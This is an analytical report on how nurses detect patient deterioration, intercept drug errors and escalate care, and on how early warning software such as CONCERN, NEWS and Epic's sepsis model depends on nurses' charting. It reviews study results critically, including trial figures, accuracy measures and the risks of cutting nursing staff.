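A Belgian group developed another checklist, the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale. Nurses rate nine signs from 0 to 2, including a staring gaze, restlessness, a change in skin color and trouble expressing oneself. A total of 5 or more means high risk. *Combining the Nurse Intuition Patient Deterioration Scale* (Haegdorens, Lefebvre and colleagues, 2024) compared the scale with NEWS, the English early warning score, in 313 patients.

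The main evidence against worry comes from *Data vs. Intuition*, a Chicago study by Edelson, Carey and colleagues. It looked at patients rated as high risk by eCART, a machine-learning score based on 27 vital signs and laboratory values. Nurses had labeled each patient either "stable/expected" or "managing instability".

The results vary a great deal:

| Study | What nurses recorded | Patients | AUROC, nurses alone | AUROC, warning score alone | AUROC, both |
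|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo Clinic | Worry from 0 to 4 | 3,185 | 0.92 or 0.96 | Not tested | Not tested |
| DENWIS | Worry | 3,522 | 0.81 | 0.86 | See next row |
| DENWIS | Nine indicators | 3,522 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.91 (with worry added) |
| Haegdorens and colleagues | Nine-sign intuition scale | 313 | 0.97 | 0.83 | Not given |
| Edelson and colleagues | Stable or unstable | 14,265 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

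The Dutch result is the most useful. Vital signs alone predicted slightly better than the nurses did, but the two combined did better than either alone, so the nurses must have noticed something the warning score didn't capture. The nine indicators predicted better than worry alone, and adding worry to them raised the AUROC only from 0.85 to 0.87. Apparently, most of what the nurses knew could go on a checklist, and the part they couldn't name added little to the prediction.

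The Belgian scale looks best, but that result is based on only ten patients who died, had an emergency resuscitation call or moved to intensive care unexpectedly. The scale flagged nine of them and NEWS flagged three. With so few patients, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100% for the scale, and from 7% to 65% for NEWS. The scale also raised more false alarms than NEWS, 22 compared with about 8.

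Nurses filled in the form when they could, or when they were worried, so the sample may contain too many obviously ill or obviously well patients. About three quarters of the patients with low scores were emergency admissions, compared with only a tenth of those with high scores, which is the reverse of what one would expect on an ordinary ward.

Zhao, Zhao and Liu (2024), in *Predicting patient deterioration by nurse intuition*, object that the scale doesn't define the difference between "present" and "very present", and that changes in skin color are harder to see on dark skin. A camera would have the same difficulty with dark skin. Nemati-Vakilabad, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *Validation and Psychometric Evaluation of the Persian Version*, found that Iranian nurses used the scale consistently. But they also calculated that a patient's score has to change by about 4.6 points, close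 to the alarm threshold of 5, before the change clearly exceeds measurement error.

The Chicago nurses had a harder task because they judged only patients whom the software had already rated high risk. They also had only two labels, whereas eCART runs from 0 to 100. Adding even a useless label shouldn't make a well-fitted model noticeably worse, so the drop from 0.78 to 0.75 probably came from how the team combined the labels with the eCART score. Still, this was the largest of the studies, and the nurses entered the labels during routine care rather than on a form designed for research. If a hospital adds a box for worry to its software and nurses fill it in without much thought, the box may be of little use.

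### Can software learn what nurses can't explain?

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a well-known case of tacit knowledge. Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first couldn't say. The researchers then discussed particular cases with them in detail and identified a range of signs. Some were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. One of the researchers and a colleague confirmed the signs with nurses at a second hospital and built a training program around them.

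Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, did something similar for necrotizing enterocolitis, a disease that destroys part of the bowel in premature babies. She interviewed 19 nurses and worked out how they combined the signs:

- With one or two early bowel signs, such as a growing belly, the nurse starts to suspect the disease and looks for more.
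- With two or more early bowel signs plus signs of infection, the nurse usually tells a doctor or the charge nurse.
- With any late sign, such as a hard or discolored belly, the nurse calls a doctor immediately.

A programmer could turn most of these rules into software in an afternoon, but one of the infection signs is the "look of the baby", which doesn't specify what to look for. Militello didn't test the rules on new cases, and people's accounts of how they reached a decision are not always accurate. Contrary to her expectation, experienced and newer nurses used mostly similar strategies, but even the newer ones had been nurses for at least two years.

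These interviews show that people can write down a good part of their tacit knowledge, and software doesn't need written rules for the rest. Being hard to write down therefore doesn't make it impossible to automate. Kahneman and Klein describe an experiment in which 29 clinicians used personality test results to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The researcher fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgments, without asking for any explanation. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because the clinicians were inconsistent.

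The strong claim is therefore probably wrong. But the models in that experiment had the same 11 test scores as the clinicians. A model of a ward nurse would have to work from a record that usually doesn't mention that the patient's hands are clammy or that the nurse is worried.

This leads to the weaker claim, that software can't yet do what nurses do because nobody has recorded what they perceive. It is much better supported. It is also a claim about the present, and hospitals are starting to record more:

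- **Movement.** *TRACER* (2026) describes an AI agent that goes through video of intensive care patients minute by minute and logs movements such as a turn of the head. *Continuous Patient Monitoring with AI* (2024) presents a camera system, tested in working hospitals, that follows patients' movements from day to day. Such a system might notice that a restless man has been unusually still since supper.
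- **Faces.** *Applied Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, cites a study of 34 patients in which changes in facial expression predicted admission to intensive care with an AUROC of 0.81. That is far too few patients to rely on, and the researchers found this pattern in a later analysis of the data.
- **Breathing.** *Continuous Determination of Respiratory Rate in Hospitalized Patients using Machine Learning* (2025) calculates the breathing rate from the heart signal that telemetry patients already transmit.

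Besides the inputs, software needs a record of which patients got worse. Kahneman and Klein argue that people develop trustworthy intuition only where events follow regular patterns and they get the chance to learn them. Feeling sure is not a reliable sign of being right. Nurses meet both conditions fairly well, since they see many patients and often learn within hours whether their worry was justified. A hospital's software could get better feedback than a nurse who goes home and never hears what happened to a patient.

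Some of the inputs have to be actively gathered. A patient may not mention that he feels dizzy until someone asks. A voice agent could ask, and this may matter a lot, since *Early Warning Scores to Support Continuous Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring* found that nurses often worried because the patient had reported feeling worse. But someone at the bedside still has to feel whether a belly is hard.

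## Interception and escalation: stopping errors and getting someone to act

Treatment can also harm patients. A doctor may order ten times the right dose, or the pharmacy may send up the wrong drug. Interception means stopping an error made by another person or a system before it reaches the patient. Nurses are well placed to do this because they give most medicines, so a mistake by a doctor or pharmacist usually has to get past them. Many researchers instead count "recovered" errors, which also include errors that reached the patient if someone acted in time to prevent or limit the harm.

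### How many errors nurses stop

The best-known count comes from two Boston hospitals in 1993. Leape, Bates and colleagues (1995), in *Systems Analysis of Adverse Drug Events*, studied 11 medical, surgical and intensive care units for six months. They looked only for drug errors that had injured a patient or could have. Nurse investigators visited each unit at least daily, asked staff about incidents and read every chart. They found 334 errors:

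| Stage | Errors | Intercepted | Share intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor orders the drug | 130 | 63 | 48% |
| Staff copy out and verify the order | 40 | 13 | 33% |
| Pharmacy dispenses the drug | 38 | 13 | 34% |
| Nurse gives the drug | 126 | 2 | 2% |
| All stages | 334 | 91 | 27% |

Nurses made about 78 of the 91 interceptions (86%), which means they stopped 23% of all errors. They did better with doctors' orders, where they caught 55 of 130 errors (42%).

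Some of the 126 errors at the last stage were failures to intercept an earlier mistake. If a doctor ordered an overdose and the patient received it, Leape and colleagues recorded one error for the doctor and one each for the pharmacist and the nurse, who could have stopped it.

The count also depends on who supplied the information. According to the companion paper, *Incidence of adverse drug events and potential adverse drug events* (1995), the team relied on reports from nurses and pharmacists as well as on the charts. Nurses can report the bad orders they stop but not the wrong drugs they give without noticing, so the count probably makes them look better than they are.

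A team led by Johanna Westbrook avoided part of this problem by searching for the errors itself. In a study summarized by Macquarie University, the team audited 3,291 patient records at two Sydney hospitals and found 539 prescribing errors that could have harmed a patient. Staff of all kinds had detected only 118 of them (22%). The true share may be higher, because the audit would miss cases where a nurse got an order changed by phone and wrote nothing down.

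Such undocumented catches seem to be common. *Recovery from medical errors* (2006) reports on a study of nurses in a 10-bed coronary care unit. Observers watched the nurses for 150 hours and identified 86 recovered errors, or about one every 1.7 hours. Incident reports added another 56 over 147 days, or about one every 2.6 days. Nurses stopped 98 of the 142 errors (69%) before they reached the patient. But the study counted only recovered errors, so it can't show what share of all errors the nurses caught.

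Later estimates vary widely. *Nurses' role in medical error recovery* (Gaffney, Hatcher and Milligan, 2016) reviewed 12 studies and found averages ranging from one recovered error per nurse per shift to one per week. *Medication‐related incidents at 19 hospitals* cites up to 18 interceptions per 1,000 patient-days, which would mean about one every two days on a 30-bed ward. In *Medical errors recovered by critical care nurses*, a survey by Dykes, Rothschild and Hurley (2010), nearly a quarter of the recovered errors were considered potentially lethal.

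### Nurses' own errors, and what machines catch

Leape and colleagues found that almost no errors were intercepted at the last stage, because usually nobody checks after the nurse. Westbrook's team watched 180 nurses give 7,451 doses. They found at least one error in 27.4% of the doses and a potentially harmful one in 10.2%. None of these errors appeared in an incident report.

Nurses probably don't notice most of these errors. In Balas, Scott and Rogers (2006), *Frequency and type of errors and near errors*, a little over a quarter of critical care nurses reported making an error in 28 days. The two studies took place in different settings and may have defined errors differently, but a nurse who made a potentially harmful error in one dose out of ten would make several in a week.

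Interruptions, including alerts from an AI, make this worse. *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration* tested nurses in a simulated chemotherapy clinic. When interrupted, 16 of 18 made a mistake checking the volume of drug in a syringe. After the researchers introduced countermeasures designed with staff, 11 of 19 did.

Barcode scanners add a check at the last stage. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares them with the order. Tara Cohen and colleagues at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, analyzed 288 near misses that intensive care staff reported in 2024. Nurses stopped 41% of them and barcode scanners played a part in 31%, according to Nurse.org's *Cedars-Sinai Study Finds ICU Nurses + Barcode Scanners Help Prevent Potential Patient Harm*. In another 15%, the researchers couldn't tell who or what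 had stopped the error. These figures suggest that machines now help stop a good share of errors. The nurses' share is about half what the Boston study found, but the two aren't directly comparable because the Cedars-Sinai team wasn't looking only at drug errors.

A scanner only checks that the drug and patient match the order, so it would have missed one of the Boston errors. In that case, a doctor ordered morphine, which slows the bowel, without knowing that the patient's bowel had already stopped moving.

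Ordering software can catch some bad orders. The Boston nurses intercepted 10 orders for drugs to which the patient had a known allergy, but gave the drug in five other cases. A computer with an up-to-date allergy list should catch all 15. It should also catch many of the wrong doses, which made up 50 of the 130 ordering errors. But someone still has to act on the warning. *Physician Order Entry Or Nurse Order Entry*, an Iranian study of newborns, found that warnings intercepted errors at a rate of 4.5% when doctors entered the orders and 8.1% when nurses did.

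Software therefore has the advantage when an order conflicts with the record, and the nurse has it when the order conflicts with something only a person in the room has seen.

### Adam Hart and the sepsis alert

Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in which the order came from a protocol that software had triggered. Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. While Hart was still listening to the ambulance crew's report, the hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse told him to take her to a room, measure her vital signs and start IV fluids, as the protocol required.

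When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Dialysis does the work of failing kidneys, so her body might not be able to clear the extra fluid, which could build up in her lungs. He told the charge nurse, who repeated the instruction because of the alert. Hart refused. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

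The article doesn't report what data the alert used or whether the patient had sepsis. The alert came before Hart had measured her vital signs, so it may have relied on the ambulance crew's readings, older records or both. It may have been right, since low blood pressure is a common sign of sepsis. The danger came from a protocol that called for the same fluids regardless of the patient's kidney function, and from a charge nurse who treated the alert as conclusive.

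Hart needed four things to stop the order:

- Access to the patient. He was close enough to see the catheter.
- Knowledge of the contraindication, meaning the reason why a normally useful treatment could harm this patient.
- Standing to refuse. A registered nurse answers for the care he gives and can decline to carry out an order he believes is dangerous, though he may pay for it later.
- A doctor to appeal to, who had the authority to order something else.

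Knowledge is the easiest of these for an AI to match, because textbooks cover the risk of giving fluids to dialysis patients. If the hospital had the dialysis on record, software could also find it there without seeing the catheter. In Hagland (2026), *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI*, Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, is enthusiastic about sepsis models that follow small changes in vital signs over hours and search the record for illnesses the patient forgot to mention. A system like that could have warned Hart about the fluids before he reached the room.

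However, a hospital has to provide standing and a doctor to appeal to. If an AI agent objects to an order, the hospital needs a rule on whether the order stops and who decides what happens next. Without one, nobody has to act on the objection. Before relying on an agent to object, the hospital should test whether it does, for example by planting errors for it to find.

The case is a good illustration but weak evidence. Hart believes that the fluids could have endangered the woman's life, and the doctor's decision supports him, but nobody knows what would have happened. The hospital declined to discuss the case and told the magazine that AI supports its staff's judgment and doesn't replace it. Nurses must sometimes be wrong to refuse an order, which may delay treatment for a patient with sepsis, and magazines are less likely to report those cases.

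### Escalation is more than sending a message

Hart didn't even have to find the doctor, who happened to be within earshot. On a ward at 2 a.m., escalation takes more work. For the man who is breathing 26 times a minute after bowel surgery, the RN has to:

1. work out which doctor is responsible for him tonight and get through
2. explain why this can't wait until morning
3. agree on what will happen and by when
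4. keep checking him in the meantime
5. call someone more senior, or the rapid response team, if nobody comes

A computer that texts the doctor "breathing rate 26" has only begun the first step, and the text doesn't help the patient if the doctor is handling another emergency.

Worried nurses in the Mayo Clinic study nearly always called someone, but on many wards staff often don't, even when the hospital's rules require it. The MERIT trial, published in 2005 and the largest test of rapid response teams, randomly assigned some of 23 Australian hospitals to introduce a medical emergency team. The teams did not reduce the combined number of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned intensive care admissions. Further analysis found that staff had often failed to call the team to patients who met the criteria for calling it.

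It is plausible that the teams work but staff called them too rarely to show it, since a team can't treat a patient it never hears about. But the evidence of missed calls comes from a later analysis and doesn't prove that the teams would have succeeded if staff had called them more often. A later review did link rapid response systems to fewer deaths and cardiac arrests in several settings.

### PRONTO: six months of help with escalation

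In *Prioritising Responses Of Nurses To deteriorating patient Observations (PRONTO)*, Bucknall, Considine and colleagues (2022) tried to help staff call when a patient was deteriorating. The study covered 36 wards at four hospitals in the Australian state of Victoria. All the wards received the guideline on deteriorating patients, and half of them, chosen at random, also had six months of support from specially trained nurses. These facilitators looked for obstacles on each ward, taught staff, put up reminders, checked records every month and told staff how they were doing.

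The researchers then audited records on randomly chosen days. On 2,680 of the patient-days they audited, the patient's condition met the hospital's criteria for a call, but staff made one on only 27% of those days. The records showed a review by the medical team within an hour about 8% of the time. Some of the missing calls may have been reasonable, for instance if a patient was dying and wanted only comfort, but probably not all of them. The wards weren't badly staffed by day, with one nurse for every four patients, but at night they had one for every eight.

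This is how often staff made the required call:

| Wards | Before | At 6 months | At 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| With facilitators | 19% | 25% | 23% |
| Without facilitators | 28% | 31% | 35% |

Escalation on the wards with facilitators improved at six months (odds ratio 1.47, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.04). By 12 months, six months after the support ended, the remaining gain could have been due to chance. The wards without facilitators also improved, and the difference in improvement between the two groups was never statistically significant, so the facilitators may have had little to do with even the early gain.

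At 12 months, the change in average stay favored the wards with facilitators by 2.2 days, but the change in the odds of death favored the control wards (ratio 1.89, interval 1.05 to 3.38). The paper's summary box overlooks the deaths and lists the shorter stay as the only significant difference between the groups. The whole study had only 187 deaths, and the control wards started with an unusually high death rate. The trial therefore doesn't show that the facilitators harmed anyone, but it gives no sign that they saved lives either.

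Bucknall and colleagues suggest that six months was too short for new habits to form. They also list obstacles that nurse education can't remove, such as heavy workloads, hospital hierarchy, fear of criticism and doctors who don't respond in time. Nurses whose calls are repeatedly dismissed learn to expect no help, and a poster in the break room won't change that.

### Martha's Rule: letting families call

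England has opened another route to help. Martha Mills was 13 when she died of sepsis in 2021, after staff at a London hospital failed to act on her parents' concerns. A coroner found that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier. Hospitals began introducing Martha's Rule in 2024. It has three parts:

- Staff ask patients, at least daily, how they are feeling and whether they are getting better or worse.
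- Any member of staff can ask a different team to review a patient if they think the patient's own team isn't responding.
- Patients and their families can ask for the same review.

The rule exists because nurses and doctors sometimes miss deterioration or don't act on it, so the bedside nurse is not a perfect safeguard. A mother may know better than any nurse on the ward that her daughter isn't herself. But families can't replace the nurse, because many patients have nobody with them at 2 a.m. and some are too ill or confused to call themselves.

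England didn't test the rule in a randomized trial, so a count of calls that led to treatment can't show how many patients would have died without those calls. The rule depends on a clinical team being free to come. An AI could ask the daily question or take the family's call, but someone still has to examine the patient.

### Letting the software call the team

If software alerts the rapid response team whenever a patient's early warning score passes a threshold, a nurse who is busy or afraid of annoying a surgeon can't delay the call. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, tested this on two medical wards of a British hospital. Under the old system, staff had to raise the alarm themselves. The new one calculated each patient's score and sent abnormal results to pagers carried by the ward nurses and the response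 team. A typical message gave the bed, the change in score (from 5 to 9, for example) and a number to call.

| Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,139 | 2,263 |
| Patients whose score reached 6 or more | 755 (35.3%) | 747 (33.0%) |
| Notifications to the team | 405 | 524 |
| Cardiac arrests | 14 | 2 |
| Deaths | 173 (8.1%) | 147 (6.5%) |

About as many patients became seriously ill in each period, but in the second the team heard about more of them and gave antibiotics more often. A fall in cardiac arrests this large would be unlikely by chance alone (P=0.002). The fall in deaths is less certain, with a confidence interval from 0.05 to 3.13 percentage points. These results are the best evidence here for automation, and the possible benefit is large. At the earlier death rate, about 36 more patients would have died in the second period.

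The weakness is the before-and-after design. The first period ran from October 2012 to October 2013 and the second from early 2014 to April 2015. Anything else that changed on the wards in between could have helped, including the training that came with the new equipment. The same design would have been misleading in PRONTO, where the rise from 19% to 25% would have looked like a clear success for the facilitators if there had been no control wards.

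Some of the results also suggest that the pagers weren't the whole explanation. Among patients the team was notified about, deaths fell from 22.0% to 17.3%. Among all the others, they fell by a similar proportion, from 5.8% to 4.4%. The ward nurses had pagers and color-coded screens too, which may have helped those other patients. That group may also have been healthier than before, because the team was now notified about more of the sick patients. Or care may have improved for other reasons. Cases of severe sepsis that began on the wards fell from 21 to 1, which seems too large a drop for pagers alone to explain.

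The number of notified patients with orders not to attempt resuscitation rose from 99 to 135. If staff don't try to restart a dying patient's heart, the death may not count as a cardiac arrest. These orders could therefore explain some of the drop from 14 to 2, but not why fewer patients died.

The system also left much of the work to people. Only 278 of the 2,263 patients wore a wireless sensor at any point. For the rest, nurses and assistants took the measurements on their rounds, and they entered every patient's level of consciousness by hand. Doctors and nurses came when the pager went off. The software took over one step in a rescue, passing on the alarm, and software may well be more reliable than people at that step.

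Automatic calls can waste staff time if many of them are false. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on the rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team were false positives. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are in danger. Mitchell's figure is one nurse's estimate, and Kaiser replied that it tests its systems rigorously and monitors them continuously.

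An automatic call also doesn't replace the nurse's judgment when a score is below the threshold. Under the British hospital's rules, a score of 3 went to the nurse in charge of the ward, a score of 6 to a doctor and the response team, and a score of 9 to the senior doctor on call. A breathing rate of 26 earns 3 points. If the man's other readings are still normal, no automatic call goes to the response team, and whether a doctor sees him before morning depends on a nurse.

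## Warning systems that depend on the nurses they might replace

Suppose the man's nurse measures his blood pressure at 3 a.m., although the next check isn't due until 6. The reading is normal, so it adds nothing to his early warning score. But a doctor who noticed the extra reading could guess that the nurse was worried about him.

The extra reading is a nurse-dependent signal, meaning data that exist, or carry meaning, only because a nurse chose to look, measure or write. A chest patch also takes readings at 3 a.m., but it does so for every patient who wears one, so only the values can show that a patient is ill, not the fact that a reading was taken.

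| Entry in the record | What the content reveals | What the choice reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Extra blood pressure reading by a nurse | His blood pressure | The nurse thought he needed checking |
| Scheduled heart drug not given | He missed a dose | The nurse may have judged it unsafe for him |
| Blood culture ordered by a doctor | Whether bacteria grow | The doctor suspected an infection, perhaps after a nurse called |
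| Breathing rate from a chest patch | His breathing rate | Nothing |

Some warning software uses the information in the last column as input. If a hospital cuts nurses because it has this software, the software loses some of that input.

### How CONCERN turns charting into a risk level

The clearest example is CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs), an early warning system led by researchers at Columbia University. Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues (2021), in *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, list the parts of nurses' charting that it uses. It works roughly like this:

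1. It counts how often nurses recorded each vital sign, added a comment to a reading, gave an as-needed drug, held back a scheduled drug or wrote a note. It ignores the values of the vital signs, so a heart rate of 60 and a heart rate of 160 each count as one entry.
2. It separates entries made at common times from those made at uncommon times.
3. It searches the notes for 21 topics, such as pain, an abnormal mental state or general concern.
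4. It adds the hour, the day of the week, the month and how long the patient has been in the hospital.
5. Every hour, a machine-learning model combines the past day's data into a risk of deterioration within the next 24 hours: green (low), yellow (increased) or red (high).

*Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024) gives two examples of nursing decisions that raise a patient's predicted risk. A nurse may check vital signs every two hours when the ward's policy requires checks only every six. Or a nurse may withhold metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's heart rate, usually around 90, is near 60.

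One reason to throw away the values is that they can mislead. Nurses told the researchers that they often comment on a blood oxygen reading when they have to keep turning up the patient's oxygen to keep the reading normal. The reading looks fine while the patient gets worse, but the comment is a clue to the decline.

Nurses, doctors and other prescribers see the colored icon in the patient list that opens when they log in. They can double-click it to see the reasons for the score and its trend over up to 72 hours. The icon doesn't page anyone. The team set the system so that 2% to 3% of patients would be red and 20% to 25% yellow, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2021). On a ward of 30, that is six or seven yellow patients and usually one red patient or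 none.

CONCERN's developers say that the nurse already knows the patient is at risk, and that the system makes this visible to everyone else. It therefore mostly relays a nurse's concern, and the nurse still has to recognize the problem. Sarah Rossetti, who led the work, said in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* that the system "would not work" without nurses' decisions and the data they enter.

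Columbia also says that CONCERN detects deterioration about two days earlier than other systems. In the 2021 analysis, a red CONCERN score was roughly as informative about an event 48 hours away as a high score on NEWS, the English early warning score, was about an event 6 hours away. This 42-hour difference doesn't mean that each patient's icon turned red 42 hours before NEWS would have raised an alarm.

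### The CONCERN trial

*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether showing the score helps patients. The trial randomly assigned 74 general wards and intensive care units in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, half to display the score and half to usual care. Each of the two hospital groups took part for a year between October 2020 and October 2022. The analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care or with do-not-resuscitate orders.

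| Outcome | CONCERN (33,024 stays) | Usual care (27,869 stays) | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 181 | 265 | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.93 (0.86 to 0.99) |
| Unanticipated transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.25 (1.09 to 1.43) |
| Cardiac or respiratory arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.84 (0.66 to 1.08) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.91 (0.90 to 0.93) |

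The team reports a 35.6% lower "instantaneous risk" (hazard) of death, a 7.5% lower risk of sepsis, 11.2% shorter stays and a 24.9% higher risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care. The first figure means that, at any given moment, a patient still in the hospital who hadn't yet had one of these events was 35.6% less likely to die in the next short interval if the ward displayed the score.

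In the CONCERN group, 0.55% of patients died, compared with 0.95% in the other group. That is one fewer death for every 250 patients, according to NEJM Journal Watch, a large benefit for an icon that nobody has to click on. The extra transfers to intensive care are also consistent with doctors acting sooner, and unlike in ENCORE, deaths clearly fell as transfers rose.

### How far to trust the result

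The trial counted only the first event in each stay. If a patient was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there, the analysis counted the transfer but not the death. The figures confirm this, because the counts of the four events and of discharges without one add up exactly to the number of stays in each group. CONCERN could therefore have lowered the death count partly by getting patients into intensive care before they died.

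This probably doesn't explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 extra patients had died, more than half of the gap in deaths would remain. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* summarizes a later analysis of 1,013 stays with an unanticipated transfer that found lower mortality among patients from CONCERN wards. But if the score prompts doctors to transfer less sick patients, those patients will die less often anyway. A count of all deaths in each group, whatever happened first, would be more convincing.

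The groups also differed somewhat. Usual-care patients were a year older on average and had more other illnesses, and 12 of the usual-care units were intensive care units, compared with 9 in the CONCERN group. The team adjusted for all these differences. Patients also moved between CONCERN and usual-care units, so the analysis assigned each event to the unit where the patient had spent most of that 12-hour shift. Chance alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference in deaths among so many patients, but the exact figure of 35.6% is less certain.

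The 11.2% figure for length of stay looks like a mistake. The adjusted ratio of 0.914 means stays were 8.6% shorter, and the average stays of 157.9 and 172.7 hours give the same reduction.

Columbia University describes a study that applied the method to data from 208 American hospitals and found that charting patterns predicted deterioration there too. Columbia calls the study independent, but Rossetti and Kenrick Cato, who lead the CONCERN project, helped write it. Nobody has yet repeated the randomized trial, so it is less certain that the fall in deaths would recur elsewhere.

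### Scores based on vital signs

CONCERN's result stands out because evidence that other scores save lives is weak. NEWS, which is mandatory in English hospitals, uses vital-sign values. *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)* (Scott, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 20 studies that compared care with and without it. Across 11 studies, the odds of death were 21% lower with the score (odds ratio 0.79, 95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.94).

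That average depends on the weakest studies. Seventeen of the 20 only compared a hospital before and after it introduced the score. The only randomized trial, with 69,656 Belgian patients, found no difference in deaths, and neither did a comparison covering 13 million English patients. When Scott and colleagues removed results that had appeared only as conference abstracts, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 (0.78 to 1.07), so the remaining effect could be due to chance.

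No study found that NEWS harmed patients, and most found that it predicts deterioration. Scott and colleagues suspect that staff don't always follow its escalation rules. Deaths fell more in studies that introduced the score together with training or a rapid response team, which fits their suspicion, though most of these studies had the same weak design.

NEWS depends on nurses less than CONCERN does, because a breathing rate of 26 means much the same whoever counts it. But a score can't rise until someone takes and enters new readings, and staff in Portsmouth often missed checks on the sickest patients.

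### Sepsis models that follow the doctor

Doctors' orders also reflect their suspicions. Once a doctor has ordered antibiotics, software can predict sepsis quite well from the order, but the prediction comes too late to be useful.

The best-studied case is the sepsis model from Epic, the company whose record system many American hospitals use. Its first version used antibiotics as an input. In 2021 Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at the University of Michigan. According to the review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, it had an AUROC of 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It caught only 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

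*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the sepsis model's accuracy came from clinicians' own actions. The study used 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and identified when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test (a blood test often used when doctors suspect sepsis). In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered one of these before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

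| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the model did no better than guessing. But earlier predictions are also harder, because the record contains less information. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores and patient history, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So more than half of the drop in the Epic model's AUROC, from 0.62 to 0.47, may have come from the harder task, and the rest from losing information that clinicians' actions had added to the record. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organizations using the model in different workflows had published evidence of its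 benefits.

The second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, does much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 stays and emergency visits at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the sepsis criteria, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 for predictions made before clinicians' first order. At the threshold they tested, correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. This version therefore does more than copy doctors.

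The new version may still depend on nurses. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it uses nurses' assessments and records of the drugs patients received. A worried nurse may assess a patient several times before the doctor orders anything, and Wong and colleagues' test includes the records of those assessments. To find out how much they matter, someone would have to remove them and run the model again.

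The new figures have other limitations. The study counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, so it left out any case they never recognized. It also excluded 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases because they began in the first hour, before a blood count was available.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers score it. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, got an AUROC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. Wong and colleagues also got lower figures for separate predictions, though theirs were above 0.62, at 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis in the next four hours. A nurse has to respond to the current score without knowing whether it will be the patient's highest.

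### Keep the model and halve the nurses

Suppose a ward has 30 patients, six nurses and a working copy of CONCERN. The hospital reasons that the software now watches for deterioration, and cuts the nurses to three. Each nurse then has ten patients instead of five, and half as much time for each.

The nurses will probably drop optional work first. They still have to do each patient's scheduled checks and give medicines, so they skip the extra reading at 3 a.m. and the comment beside it. CONCERN relies most on these entries. The man who had bowel surgery is just as ill as before, but his icon may stay green simply because nobody has had time to look at him, whereas on the old ward green usually meant that a nurse had seen him and wasn't worried.

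Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, and that an extra check by a nurse is what turns an icon yellow:

| | Six nurses | Three nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients who get an extra check | 30 of 50 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Other patients who get an extra check | 95 of 950 (10%) | 32 of 950 (3%) |
| Yellow patients who are really deteriorating | 30 of 125 (24%) | 10 of 42 (24%) |
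| Deteriorating patients who stay green | 20 | 40 |

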